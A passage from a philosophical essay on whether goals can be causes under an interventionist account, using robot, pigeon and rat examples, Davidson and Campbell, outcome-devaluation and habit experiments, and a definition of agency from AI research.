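- If Sophie pecks at every red, the speaker says "red", which brings the literal listener 0.5 on average, whereas "scarlet" brings him 0. If she pecks only at scarlet, the speaker says "scarlet", because "red" would cost him 0.5 on average.
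- Bob can work this out. When he hears "red", he concludes that crimson will do, takes the bet and wins 1.

Suppose that Sophie pecks at every shade of red. Without an explanation, Bob would win 0.5 on average. If someone tells him "red", he wins 1, so that explanation scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If someone tells him "scarlet", he declines the bet and wins nothing, so that explanation scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The proportional cause, red, is therefore the better one to cite, even though the scoring has no built-in preference for proportionality.

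But some of that preference comes from what "because" is taken to mean. Harding and colleagues say that almost any account of actual causation will do for their purposes. But if Bob used a standard as weak as M*, both statements would be true on both possibilities. The speaker would have no reason to choose one over the other, and Bob would learn nothing from her choice. At least in this example, the model yields proportionality only if it starts from a notion of cause that is already somewhat selective.

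If Bob has the complete map, he takes the bet whatever the speaker says, so both explanations score zero. On this account, the advantage of "red" depends on what the listener does not yet know and what he wants to do. Harding and colleagues accept this kind of result, allowing that the best explanation for a listener with unusual beliefs or interests may lack some of the standard virtues.

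## Defining a goal as a variable that can be intervened on

The trainer can test whether redness matters to Sophie by swapping the red card for one of another colour. When someone explains a monkey's reach by its goal of getting the fruit, it is less clear what an experimenter would have to change to test this. People also use the word "goal" for several different things, and not all of them can cause behaviour.

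Consider a delivery robot that can go to a kitchen or to a workshop and is now on its way to the kitchen. "Its goal is the kitchen" might refer to any of these:

- *A present internal state that represents an outcome.* A cell in the robot's memory contains the entry "kitchen", and the planning program reads that cell.
- *The future outcome itself.* In ten minutes the robot will be in the kitchen.
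- *A summary of observed behaviour.* On every run so far, the robot has ended up in the kitchen.
- *The history that shaped the agent.* The engineers tried many programs and kept the one that reached the kitchen.

### Which of the four an intervention can set

An engineer can overwrite the memory cell while the robot stands still. The edit doesn't change the wheels or the map, so it can affect where the robot goes only through the program that reads the cell. The internal state therefore gives us a proper goal variable, with the values *kitchen* and *workshop*. People and animals can have several goals at once, and goals that can occur together should have separate variables, as the colour of Sophie's card and the worm did.

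The future outcome comes too late to cause the behaviour that leads to it. If someone locks the kitchen door when the robot is halfway there, the outcome changes but the first half of the route does not. The outcome may also never occur. If a monkey reaches for fruit that someone has just removed, the reach still has a cause.

A summary of behaviour fails for a different reason: it can't be changed without directly changing the behaviour it sums up. To make it false that the robot ended up in the kitchen on all ten runs, someone has to change where it went on at least one of them. In *Data-Mining Probabilists or Experimental Determinists*, Richardson, Schulz and Gopnik have a character in a dialogue decline to discuss whether *X* causes 2*X*, and a summary stands in much the same relation to the behaviour it sums up. A record of the first ten runs is distinct from the eleventh run and may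 predict it well, but altering the record would not change where the robot goes, just as altering a barometer's reading would not change the weather. Ohmura and colleagues similarly criticise theories that define an agent as whatever an observer can predict by attributing beliefs and goals to it, because they hold that such prediction does not identify the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

The history is harder to classify. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished a *triggering* cause, which sets a process off, from a *structuring* cause, which explains why the process is set up as it is. A visitor who presses a doorbell triggers the ring, and the electrician's earlier work explains why the button rings a bell instead of opening the door. In Sophie's case, the red card is the triggering cause of the peck and her training is the structuring cause.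 Dretske thought that what an internal state represents could be a structuring cause of behaviour. On his account, an animal's internal state comes to control a movement because, during learning, it indicated something about the world, such as the presence of food.

An experimenter can intervene on history by training another animal differently, which would change its later behaviour. History is therefore a cause of behaviour, but it works through the present state. If two robots have identical memories, programs and bodies, they will make the same movements in the same surroundings, even if one of them got its program by accident. To redirect a robot, someone needs to know its present state, which its history explains.

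| What "goal" refers to | Can an intervention set it without setting the behaviour directly? | Relation to the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| present internal state | yes, by editing the state | can cause it |
| future outcome | yes, for example by locking the kitchen door, but this does not change the behaviour that came before | an effect of it |
| summary of behaviour | no, because changing the summary means changing the behaviour | a description of it |
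| history | yes, by changing the training before the behaviour occurs | causes it by way of the present state |

### The objection that goals are tied to actions by meaning

In the 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers held that no goal or reason could be a cause, including a goal in the first of these senses. Their main argument was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. For example, we understand wanting to turn on the light partly by understanding what turning on the light is. A. I. Melden was a leading defender of this argument. The best-known reply is a 1963 paper that Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. According to Lepore and Ludwig, the paper was so successful that Davidson's view quickly became the orthodox one.

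Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, separates three versions of the argument and Davidson's answer to each:

1. *Giving a reason only redescribes the action, so there is one event and not two.* Davidson answers that people often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. To say that someone was burned is to redescribe an injury in terms of what caused it, and the injury is still distinct from the fire.
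2. *The relation between a reason and an action is logical.* Davidson asks which logical relation this is supposed to be. "I wanted to turn on the light" does not entail "I flipped the switch". It has more in common with "I turned on the light", but he regards that link as grammatical.
3. *Statements about reasons are true by definition, whereas causal statements are empirical.* Davidson points out that any true causal statement can be turned into a trivial one. If *A* caused *B*, then "the cause of *B* caused *B*" is also true. Whether a statement is trivial depends on how it describes the events, and whether it is true depends on the events themselves.

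Davidson also gave a positive argument that reasons are causes. A driver approaching a turn raises his arm. He knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, so he has a reason to raise it. But he might have raised it for some other reason, such as to wave at a friend. He acted on his reason to signal only if he raised his arm *because* of it, and Davidson saw no satisfactory account of this "because" other than a causal one.

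These replies establish less than an interventionist needs. For Davidson, causation holds between events, however they are described. In his example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another. The event reported on page 5 therefore caused the event reported on page 13, although nobody would look for a law about page numbers. He thought the laws behind human action might also use different terms from our everyday descriptions, classifying events as neurological, chemical or physical. On his account, then, a desire could cause an action even if its being a desire *for coffee* had nothing to do with the result. Choosing between levels of description requires knowing whether the content of the desire matters, so an interventionist has to ask whether changing what the agent wants would change what it does.

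The old objection is right that cause and effect must be distinct variables, which RED and SCARLET are not. Suppose we define "has the goal of reaching the kitchen" as "goes to the kitchen whenever the way is open". A robot with this goal then goes to the kitchen by definition when the way is open, so no experiment could find otherwise. Davidson discusses the same problem with solubility. "It is water-soluble and was placed in water" entails "it dissolved". He thinks it would be far more interesting to explain the dissolving by a particular crystalline structure, because only experiment could connect the two.

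He denied that desires are like solubility, since we do not define a desire by a single test. People also express desires in feelings and in actions that do not serve the desire. The robot's memory cell similarly lets us identify its goal separately from its behaviour. The cell can contain "kitchen" while the robot drives to the workshop because of a faulty map, or stays where it is because a wheel has jammed. Any cell entry can occur with any destination, so whether the entry affects the destination is an empirical question. Goals defined by behaviour can still be real, but the claim that they cause that behaviour is empty.

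### Why a goal needs a belief

On Davidson's account, a reason for an action consists of a *pro-attitude*, meaning a desire or any other favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that the action is of that kind. A woman who wants coffee and believes that the kitchen is on the left goes left. If she still wanted coffee but believed that the kitchen was on the right, she would go right.

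Suppose the robot stands in front of two doors, one to the kitchen and one to the workshop. Its map, which may be wrong, serves as its beliefs.

| Goal | Door to the kitchen, according to the map | Which way the robot turns |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen | left | left |
| kitchen | right | right |
| workshop | left | right |
| workshop | right | left |

With either map, changing the goal changes the turn. Suppose the engineer sets the goal at random in a large fleet of robots, half with one map and half with the other. Half the robots with the kitchen as their goal turn left, and so do half the robots with the workshop as theirs. The goal therefore carries 0 bits of information about the turn across the fleet, even though it affects the turn in every robot. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (2007), Woodward allows for this by counting one variable as a total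 cause of another if an intervention on the first alone would change the second for *some* values of the remaining variables.

So an experimenter who wants to know whether a goal matters has to hold some things fixed and leave others alone:

- The agent's beliefs about how to reach each outcome should stay the same, along with its abilities, its other goals and its surroundings.
- Whatever the goal works through should be free to change. If the engineer freezes the robot's route plan and then edits the memory cell, the robot will carry on as before, but this does not show that the goal is idle.
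- The realizer of the goal, here the physical state of the memory cell, also has to be free to change, as Woodward's revised definition of an intervention allows.

The table also shows why one action is weak evidence of a goal. A robot that turns left may be heading for the kitchen with a map that places the kitchen on the left, or for the workshop with a map that places the workshop on the left. We can distinguish these possibilities by changing the robot's goal while keeping its map fixed, or its map while keeping its goal fixed, but not by watching it turn.

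A goal and a matching belief can also cause a movement without making it intentional. Speaks shows this with a case from a later essay by Davidson, in which a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The case meets Woodward's minimal condition, because without the want the climber would have held on.

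A second intervention distinguishes the two kinds of climber. Suppose the other man's rope hangs from a clip, and the climber must open the clip to be rid of him. A climber acting on his goal would open it, whereas the unnerved climber's hands would shake and slip as before. The unnerved climber's movement does not adjust to what the goal requires. This fits one of the proposals Speaks mentions, which makes *continued guidance* the mark of an intentional movement. An investigator therefore has to vary the agent's circumstances as well as its goal before concluding that it acted in pursuit of that goal.

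### Campbell on intervening on a mind

Changing what a person wants is harder than editing a robot's memory. In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, the philosopher John Campbell thinks much of the research on psychological causes fits interventionism easily, but he takes up three problems: what makes a causal relation psychological instead of merely biological, how reasons can be causes, and whether an inquiry into psychological causes has to be an inquiry into mechanisms.

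The second problem affects goals directly. By the first condition on interventions, an intervention on a variable must be its only cause, so it must cut the variable off from whatever normally controls it. People usually acquire goals because they see some reason to. An ideal intervention on a woman's goal would bypass all her reasons, so that she wanted to go to the workshop whatever she thought of the idea. Kaiserman (2018) reports in *Interventionism and mental surgery* that Campbell concluded this "surgical" requirement has to be amended for psychology. Someone whose wants were installed from outside might no longer act as a rational agent, and her actions would then be poor evidence about how people ordinarily act on their goals.

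The requirement can be relaxed, though this has a modest drawback. If an employer tosses a coin to choose whom to ask to go to the workshop, the employees still decide for themselves whether to adopt the goal. The coin is unrelated to their other reasons, so a difference in where the asked and unasked employees go is due to the request. The employer also needs the request to affect where people go only through the goal. It may not do so, because a request to go to the workshop may also suggest that the workshop is open or that the boss is there.

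Eronen (2018), in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, argues that this is the usual situation in psychology. He expects psychological interventions to be both "soft", meaning that they influence a state without fixing it, and "fat-handed", meaning that they also change other things. He believes there are currently no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. He also argues that researchers can realistically achieve control only over groups, and that findings about groups do not carry over to individuals. The fleet of robots with different maps is an extreme case of that last point. Eronen's objection concerns what researchers can find out and does not show that goals have no effects.

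Despite these difficulties, Rescorla (2018) argues in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* that psychologists explain behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered certain factors, including psychological states. His examples come mainly from research that treats perception as a form of statistical inference.

Campbell's idea of a *control variable* is useful for deciding which psychological states to cite as causes. The position of a radio's tuning dial is a control variable for what comes out of the speaker, because each setting has a specific and systematic effect. Poking at the circuits could also change the sound, but most pokes would produce noise or silence. In Campbell's main example, a physicist from Mars knows everything about the particles in a group of academics who meet every Friday at 11 a.m., but does not know that they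 have minds. No physical quantity the physicist could adjust would shift the meeting neatly from one hour to another, but changing the time the members have agreed on would. An agent's goal can likewise be a control variable for where the agent ends up, and people can use it without knowing the mechanism.

Campbell later decided that interventions do not capture everything people mean by a mental cause. *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell* (2023), a review of his 2020 book, explains that he treats general and particular claims differently. Randomised trials can show that humiliation causes depression. But he thinks we find out whether Sally's humiliation caused *her* depression by tracing the process in her mind, which we do by imagining her point of view, guided by what she says and does. The reviewer notes that imaginative understanding is less likely than perception of physical objects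 to reveal its own mistakes.

That worry is serious for goals, because even the agent may be wrong about which goal he acted on. In one of Davidson's examples, a man poisons Charles and believes he does it to save Charles pain, but he also wants Charles out of the way. Imagining his point of view reveals both motives but not which one led to the poisoning. The relevant question is whether he would have poisoned Charles if he had had only one of them. Even if nobody can carry out that test, it makes the dispute clearer than the idea of a mental process does.

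### Two robots and six paths

Suppose now that the delivery robot works in a building whose movable walls can be set to one of three layouts, A, B or C. In each layout one path leads to the kitchen and another to the workshop, so there are six paths in all. The first robot is a planner with a goal cell and an accurate map of the current layout. It works out a path to whichever room the cell specifies.

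Suppose the engineer sets each goal half the time and, independently, each layout a third of the time. The destination then has an entropy of 1 bit, and the path log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Once she has set the goal, the destination is certain, but three paths remain possible, one for each layout, so the remaining uncertainty about the path is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The goal therefore carries 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit of information about the path.

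| What the engineer sets | Bits about the destination (out of 1) | Bits about the path (out of 2.58) |
|---|---|---|
| goal | 1 | 1 |
| layout | 0 | 1.58 |
| goal and layout | 1 | 2.58 |

The goal has the right amount of detail to explain the robot's destination. The layout and the voltages in the memory cell add nothing to that explanation. The goal alone is too coarse to explain why the robot took a particular one of the six paths, so we also need the layout. Once the layout is fixed, only two paths remain, and the goal determines which one the robot takes.

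The second robot has no goal cell and does no planning. It stores one path for each of the three layouts and follows the path listed for the layout it detects. All three paths happen to lead to the kitchen. The two robots take the same paths, and an observer could predict both perfectly by assuming that their goal is the kitchen. They behave differently once the engineer starts making changes.

| Change the engineer makes | Destination in layout A | Destination in layout B | Destination in layout C |
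|---|---|---|---|
| planner: set the goal cell to "workshop" | workshop | workshop | workshop |
| stored paths: replace the path for A | workshop | kitchen | kitchen |
| stored paths: replace the paths for A and B | workshop | workshop | kitchen |
| stored paths: replace all three | workshop | workshop | workshop |

Redirecting the planner takes one edit, while redirecting the other robot takes three. If the engineer sets the path for layout A, choosing the kitchen or the workshop path with equal probability, and leaves the other two paths unchanged, that setting determines the destination only in layout A. Averaged over the layouts, it therefore carries only about 0.19 bits about the destination.

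By Woodward's test, the list contains three variables, because the engineer can set each path independently. Someone might still treat the whole list as a single variable with the values "all paths lead to the kitchen" and "all paths lead to the workshop". Setting this variable would fix the destination in every layout, just as the goal cell does. But each of the three paths can lead to either room, so the list has eight possible settings, and the single variable covers only two of them. The other six send the robot to the kitchen in some layouts and to the workshop in others, which no setting of the planner's goal cell does. Using only these two values is like allowing only scarlet and cyan as the colours of Sophie's card, because it picks out convenient values and ignores the rest.

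The engineer could also install a switch that rewrites all three paths at once. This single variable would fix the destination in all three layouts, where it would do everything a goal cell does. In a fourth layout, for which the robot has no path, the switch would do nothing, but the planner could work out a new path. Whether a state functions as a goal therefore depends on which circumstances we consider, and is a matter of degree, as stability is.

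### Using difference-making to defend intentional agency

If an agent has such a goal variable, we can ask whether its intentions or its brain states cause its actions. This matters because a well-known argument against free will concludes that people do not really control what they do, since their brains cause their movements. The account that List and Menzies apply to the monkey offers a reply, because it implies that the monkey's intention makes the difference to its reach and the exact firing pattern does not.

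List gave this reply a larger role in his 2019 book *Why Free Will Is Real*. He holds that free will requires a person to be an agent who acts on goals, to have alternatives to choose from, and to control the action causally. He argues that people meet the first requirement because our best explanations of human behaviour need beliefs and goals, and that such a need is the ordinary scientific ground for accepting that something exists. He uses the account of difference-making to support the third requirement, causal control.

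The two robots raise a difficulty for combining these arguments. Suppose the second robot had a stored path for each of a million layouts, all leading to the kitchen. In practice nobody could predict its behaviour without saying that it was heading for the kitchen, so it would be hard to explain what it did without mentioning the goal. But the robot would still have no state that made the difference between going to the kitchen and going to the workshop. The usefulness of goals in explanation is evidence for a goal variable, because a single state that organises much behaviour is usually more likely than a million separate states that happen to agree. But it is not proof, so the claim that people have causal control also needs support from interventions.

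Critics of List and Menzies also object that their account makes causation depend on what the inquirer wants to know. Suppose the patient who took 150 mg of the drug recovers in five days. A doctor who asks why the patient recovered at all should cite a dose of at least 150 mg. Another doctor, who asks why recovery took exactly five days, may have to cite a dose of exactly 150 mg. If only the proportional cause is a cause, the two doctors seem to disagree about what caused the recovery, although they agree on all the facts. Similarly, when someone reaches for something, the intention would be the cause of the reach, and the neural state would be the cause of the arm's exact path.

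We should expect some dependence on description for actions, however. In another of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. He made only one movement, but he turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally. Likewise, an intention can explain the movement as a reach for the fruit without explaining every twitch in it. The complaint is a stronger objection to the slogan that the brain did *not* do it. On Woodward's weaker condition, both the intention and the neural state are causes. A defender of agency can accept that, because control requires the intention to be a cause, but not the only one.

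Others doubt that interventionism can supply the defence at all. Baumgartner (2013), in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, asks whether the revised versions of interventionism can ground causation by higher-level states, and he notes that many writers assume they can without argument. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) suggest weakening supervenience to a probabilistic relation. The everyday part of the defence doesn't depend on how interventions are finally defined. If the entry in the planning robot's goal cell fixes where the robot goes and the exact voltages do not, the engineer has good reason to cite the entry.

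But the robot also shows that this establishes little about agency. A thermostat's setting is a goal variable in the same sense, since changing it changes the temperature that the heating system maintains. Ohmura and colleagues place goal-directedness at the bottom of a four-level scale, below switching between goals, generating new ones and, at the top, the kind of self-determination that philosophers usually have in mind when they discuss free will and responsibility. The planner passes every test for having a goal that causes its behaviour, but the engineer chose the goal. Showing that intentions make a difference to behaviour rebuts the claim that they are idle, but it doesn't settle whether an agent is responsible for having them.

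### Goals that explain without causing

Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology, argues that a goal can explain behaviour without causing it. In his 2015 book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* and in earlier papers, he describes a goal-directed system as one that reaches a certain end state from many starting points and compensates for disturbances. The goal is the end state, so it is closest to the second of the four things called a goal. Walsh agrees that a later state cannot cause an earlier one. He argues that the end still explains the means that cause it, because the system does what the end requires in the circumstances and would have done something else if the end had been different.

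An interventionist will ask how someone could change the end so that the means change with it. With the planner, the only way is to change something in the robot beforehand, such as the goal cell, so Walsh's claim about what would have happened depends on an ordinary causal claim about the cell. His account is not redundant, though, because some systems have no such cell. An embryo may recover from an injury and develop into a normal adult, although no single part of it stores a description of the adult. The embryo also differs from the robot with stored paths because it compensates for injury, whereas that robot would keep following its list if someone moved a wall halfway through a run.

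Walsh's kind of explanation is also useful when the goal variable alone cannot explain a change in behavior. Suppose the planner has the kitchen as its goal all day, and at noon the walls move from layout A to layout B. The robot takes a new path. The goal has not changed, so the change in layout made the difference. But the new layout would not have led the robot to take that path unless the path led to the kitchen, and an explanation that mentions only the walls omits this. The explanation "It went that way because that is now the way to the kitchen" includes it. This explanation is consistent with interventionism, provided that the engineer could have sent the robot down the other path by changing its goal.

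## Experiments that change an agent's goal and watch its behaviour

An engineer can redirect a robot by overwriting the memory cell that stores its goal. A rat has no such cell, but psychologists can change how much it values a food, and since the early 1980s they have done so to test whether rats press levers in order to get food. More recently, computer scientists have begun editing the internal states of trained neural networks for a similar purpose. In both fields, a change in behaviour counts as evidence about the goal only if the experimenter has changed the goal and little else.

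### What the experimenter has to keep fixed

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever that delivers sucrose pellets. It may press because it wants sucrose and expects the lever to deliver it. Or the sight of the lever may simply set off the movement, whatever the pellets are now worth to the rat. The two explanations predict the same behaviour while the rat likes sucrose. An experimenter can separate them by making the pellets unattractive and seeing whether the rat presses less, but several conditions have to hold:

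- The rat must still expect the lever to produce pellets. Otherwise the experimenter has changed a belief as well as a goal.
- It must be as able to press as before. A rat that is still nauseous may press less because it is ill.
- It must not learn anything new about pressing during the test. If each press delivered a pellet that the rat now disliked, the pellet would punish the press, and even a rat without any goal would slow down.
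- The result should not depend on how the experimenter made the pellets unattractive. This is best checked by doing it in a second way.

The third condition is why the lever delivers no food during the test. Psychologists call this an *extinction test*. Nelson (2006) explains in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that leaving out the food means the test measures what the rat has already learned. Rats press less and less when no food arrives, so the experimenter has to compare them with other rats that take the same test but still like the food.

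### Making the food aversive

Adams and Dickinson published the first successful experiment of this kind in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and so learned to associate the pellets with illness. A control group received both, but at separate times. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the first group ate fewer pellets than the control group and pressed the lever less in the extinction test.

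The control rats had also been ill and had learned the same thing about the lever, but the two groups differed in how attractive they found the pellets. The value of the food therefore meets Woodward's condition M* for the rate of pressing, in rats with this much training. The rats whose food had lost its value still pressed the lever, though, and Adams and Dickinson suspected that these remaining presses were habitual. The value of the food explains why these rats pressed less than the control group, but not why they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

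However, pairing sucrose with illness may have changed the rat's belief about sucrose and not the value it places on it. On a signalling account, the rat avoids the lever because it has learned that sucrose predicts illness. Balleine and Dickinson had tested this account in 1991. They reasoned that if sucrose works as a signal, a single pairing with illness should reduce pressing. If the rat instead has to discover that sucrose now tastes bad, it should keep pressing until it has tasted sucrose again. In their experiments, only rats that had tasted the sucrose again pressed less. They called this *incentive learning*, meaning that the rat learns the new value of a food by consuming it.

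The result gives some reason to think that the treatment changes a value. The second taste might instead teach the rat a fact, that sucrose is unpleasant. But this is a belief about how much the rat would like the food, and having it comes close to what most people mean by no longer wanting the food.

### Illness and satiety as two ways to change one value

Other researchers had found that rats pressed less even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on when the lever press came in the sequence of actions. In some laboratories the rat had to press a lever and then push a panel to reach the food, so the press came early, while in others there was no panel and the press came last.

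They tested this with 16 thirsty rats. To get a drink, each rat had to pull a chain and press a lever in a set order. The chain came first for half the rats and the lever for the other half. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, the rats had one session with sucrose solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the drug with the sucrose. Both groups had worked at similar rates during the sucrose session, as the first two rows of the table show.

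| Measure | Injected at once | Injected after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First action, sucrose session | 5.8 a minute | 5.5 a minute |
| Second action, sucrose session | 6.9 a minute | 6.5 a minute |
| First action, extinction test next day | no reliable difference between groups | no reliable difference between groups |
| Second action, extinction test next day | reliably lower | reliably higher |

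In a further experiment, every rat received the injection immediately. Half then tasted sucrose again and half tasted water. Tasting the sucrose reduced the first action in the later test but did not affect the second.

Balleine, Dickinson and colleagues had earlier studied a similar chain with food pellets as the reward. Instead of making the rats ill, the researchers let them eat their ordinary food until they were full. Again, the rats performed the second action less, but they performed the first action less only if they had tasted the pellets while full.

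Illness lastingly lowers the value of one food, whereas satiety lowers the value of many foods and wears off in hours. Both produced the same pattern, which is good evidence that the rats responded to the reward's lowered value and not to a peculiarity of lithium chloride. The two treatments are different realizers of one change, and the relation between value and action is insensitive to which of them occurs. But these experiments did not compare the size of the two effects in the same group of rats, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that both effects go in the same direction.

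The chain also shows that "the food has lost its value" is too coarse a description of the cause, because the effect of that loss on the first action depends on whether the rat has tasted the food since the change. The doctor had the same problem with total cholesterol, and the remedy is to split the variable. For the first action, the proportional cause is the value the rat has experienced. For the second, citing the illness or the full stomach is enough. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to a Pavlovian process, in which the food's associations act on the animal directly. An experimenter can set these two causes separately, so they are two variables by Woodward's test, even though everyday English uses one phrase, "it no longer wants the food", for both.

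### Long training and habit

In 1982, Adams reported that long training removes the effect. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after the food became aversive, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as their controls. The rats trained longer had also developed the aversion. When the lever delivered the food again in a later test, the devalued rats pressed less than the controls after both short and long training.

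Psychologists take this insensitivity as the mark of a *habit*, a response that a stimulus triggers whatever the consequences. But more training means more presses, more food and more days in the cage, and Adams tried to find out which of these mattered. The table lists his groups as Nelson describes them. In the first pair, every press earned a reward. In the other groups, after the first 50 rewards, the rats had to press nine or ten times on average for each further one. The numbers of presses are approximate and calculated from these rules.

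| Training | Rewards | Presses | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| every press rewarded | 100 | 100 | yes |
| every press rewarded | 500 | 500 | no |
| one in nine rewarded, over 2 days | 100 | 500 | yes |
| one in nine rewarded, over 10 days | 100 | 500 | no |
| one in ten rewarded, short | 100 | 550 | yes |
| one in ten rewarded, long | 500 | 4,550 | no |
| as the short group, plus 400 free rewards with the lever withdrawn | 500 | 550 | no |

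Repetition alone cannot explain these results. The rats in the third row pressed as often as those in the second, but only the rats in the second row became insensitive. The last row is the most surprising, because free food without any pressing was enough to remove the effect. "The rat has pressed the lever many times" is therefore a poor description of what makes a habit. Exposure to the food and the spacing of training both seem to matter.

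Whether devaluation reduces pressing also depends on the rule that connects presses to food. On a *ratio* schedule, the rat earns food after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. On an *interval* schedule, a press earns food only after some time has passed since the last reward, so pressing faster brings little more. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams trained rats on both kinds in 1983. They matched some groups for the chance that a press would earn food and others for the time between rewards. Under either kind of matching, rats on ratio schedules pressed less after devaluation, and rats on interval schedules did not.

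Some experiments contradict the finding about long training. In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla trained each rat to make two responses for the same reward and a third for a different reward. Of the two responses that shared a reward, one received moderate training and the other extensive training. Devaluing that reward reduced both equally. Dickinson and his colleagues have suggested that a rat with several responses and rewards keeps noticing which action brings which result, whereas a rat that presses one lever at a steady rate no longer does. That would explain both sets of findings, and it fits the difference between ratio and interval schedules.

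Nelson's own experiments with rats support a similar idea. He found that habits developed as the animals reached a stable rate of responding. When he disturbed a well-practised response by changing the schedule or the size of the reward, the rats became sensitive to the value of the food again. Rats that had received amphetamine before training formed habits early.

Experiments on the brain suggest that a rat keeps its goal when it forms a habit. Killcross and Coutureau damaged one region of the rat's frontal cortex, the infralimbic cortex, before training, and the rats remained sensitive to the food's value even after long training. In a companion experiment, they temporarily switched off the same region in rats that had already formed the habit, and the rats' lever pressing again depended on the food's value. Apparently the rat still stores what it needs to act for the food, but something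 prevents this from controlling its lever pressing. This resembles the case of the robot with the frozen route plan.

The value of the food therefore meets M* for pressing only in some background circumstances. The relation is not very stable, since it can fail after extended practice with one lever, after amphetamine, or on an interval schedule. In the habitual rat, the proportional cause of a press is the presence of the lever, and the food's value makes no further difference. That value is still a structuring cause in Dretske's sense, because rewards the rat wanted set up the habit. It also still affects eating, so an overtrained rat can refuse a pellet and keep pressing the lever that used to supply it.

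### Contingency degradation as a test of belief

Devaluation changes how much the rat wants the food without changing its belief about the lever. In *contingency degradation*, the food stays as attractive as before, but the experimenter weakens the connection between pressing and food, for example by delivering food whether or not the rat presses. On an *omission schedule*, pressing prevents or delays the food, so a rat that understands the new arrangement should refrain from pressing.

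Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith used an omission schedule in 1998. Rats first learned to press two levers for pellets, earning either 120 or 360 rewards on each. Both levers then continued to supply pellets, but the experimenters also delivered sucrose solution at random times, about every 30 seconds, and pressing one lever delayed it. Rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other. Rats with more training pressed both levers at similar rates, so they kept delaying their own sucrose.

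| Treatment | Does the rat still want the reward? | Does pressing still bring it? | Rat acting for a goal | Rat with a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | presses | presses |
| devaluation | no | yes, as far as the rat knows | presses less | presses as before |
| omission schedule | yes | no, pressing delays it | presses less | presses as before, at least at first |

The second lever serves as a control, because a rat that was merely less hungry or distracted by the sucrose would press both levers less. This test is less clean than devaluation in one respect, because the rat can only find out about the new arrangement by experience, so the experimenter cannot prevent learning during the test. Given enough trials, a rat with a pure habit might also stop pressing, because unrewarded or badly timed presses weaken the habit. Early differences between the levers are therefore better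 evidence of knowledge than the level of pressing after many sessions.

A rat may also fail the devaluation test because it never acquired the belief that pressing brings food. In 2019, Urcelay and Jonkman rewarded every press but varied how soon the food came. Rats that received it at once pressed for the sake of the food, while rats that had to wait 20 seconds did not. Insensitivity to devaluation can thus mean either that practice has made pressing a habit no longer guided by the goal or that the rat never acquired the belief, and testing for the belief helps to tell which.

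### Whether people form habits in the same way

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues ran much the same test on human volunteers. Some pressed buttons for snacks for one day and others for three. The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days did not, as Adams's results would suggest.

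Other laboratories could not confirm this. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining people, using several published versions of the task. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a larger, preregistered study run by four laboratories, which also found no overall effect of the amount of training. Exploratory analyses suggested that long training produced habits in people who reported less stress, while people under more stress responded habitually from the start. Because these analyses were not planned in advance, that pattern needs a separate test.

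People do have habits, but they can override them if they have time. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had volunteers practise pressing particular keys in response to particular symbols, and then changed some of the pairings. With enough time, people pressed the new key. When the experimenters forced them to respond very quickly, well-practised volunteers often pressed the old one. Time to respond is therefore another background circumstance on which the effect of a goal depends.

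The value of a snack is therefore a difference-maker for unhurried button presses after short training, and it usually seems to remain one after long training, so the relation is more stable in people than in the rats that Adams tested. But people can guess what a test is about. A volunteer who has just eaten crisps may stop pressing for them because that seems to be what the experimenter expects. Eating the crisps would then have affected the presses by a route that bypasses the crisps' value, which an intervention on that value must not do.

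### Defining an agent by how it would adapt

Researchers who study artificial systems have also asked which systems have goals at all. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions in response to what it observes) if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast a firm, which would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe and would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

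In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to step right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows how this probability changes when an experimenter alters the ice or the cheese.

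| Chance of ending up where it steps | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it steps right | Chance of cheese if it steps left | Mouse that wants cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | steps right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | steps left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | steps left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | steps right |

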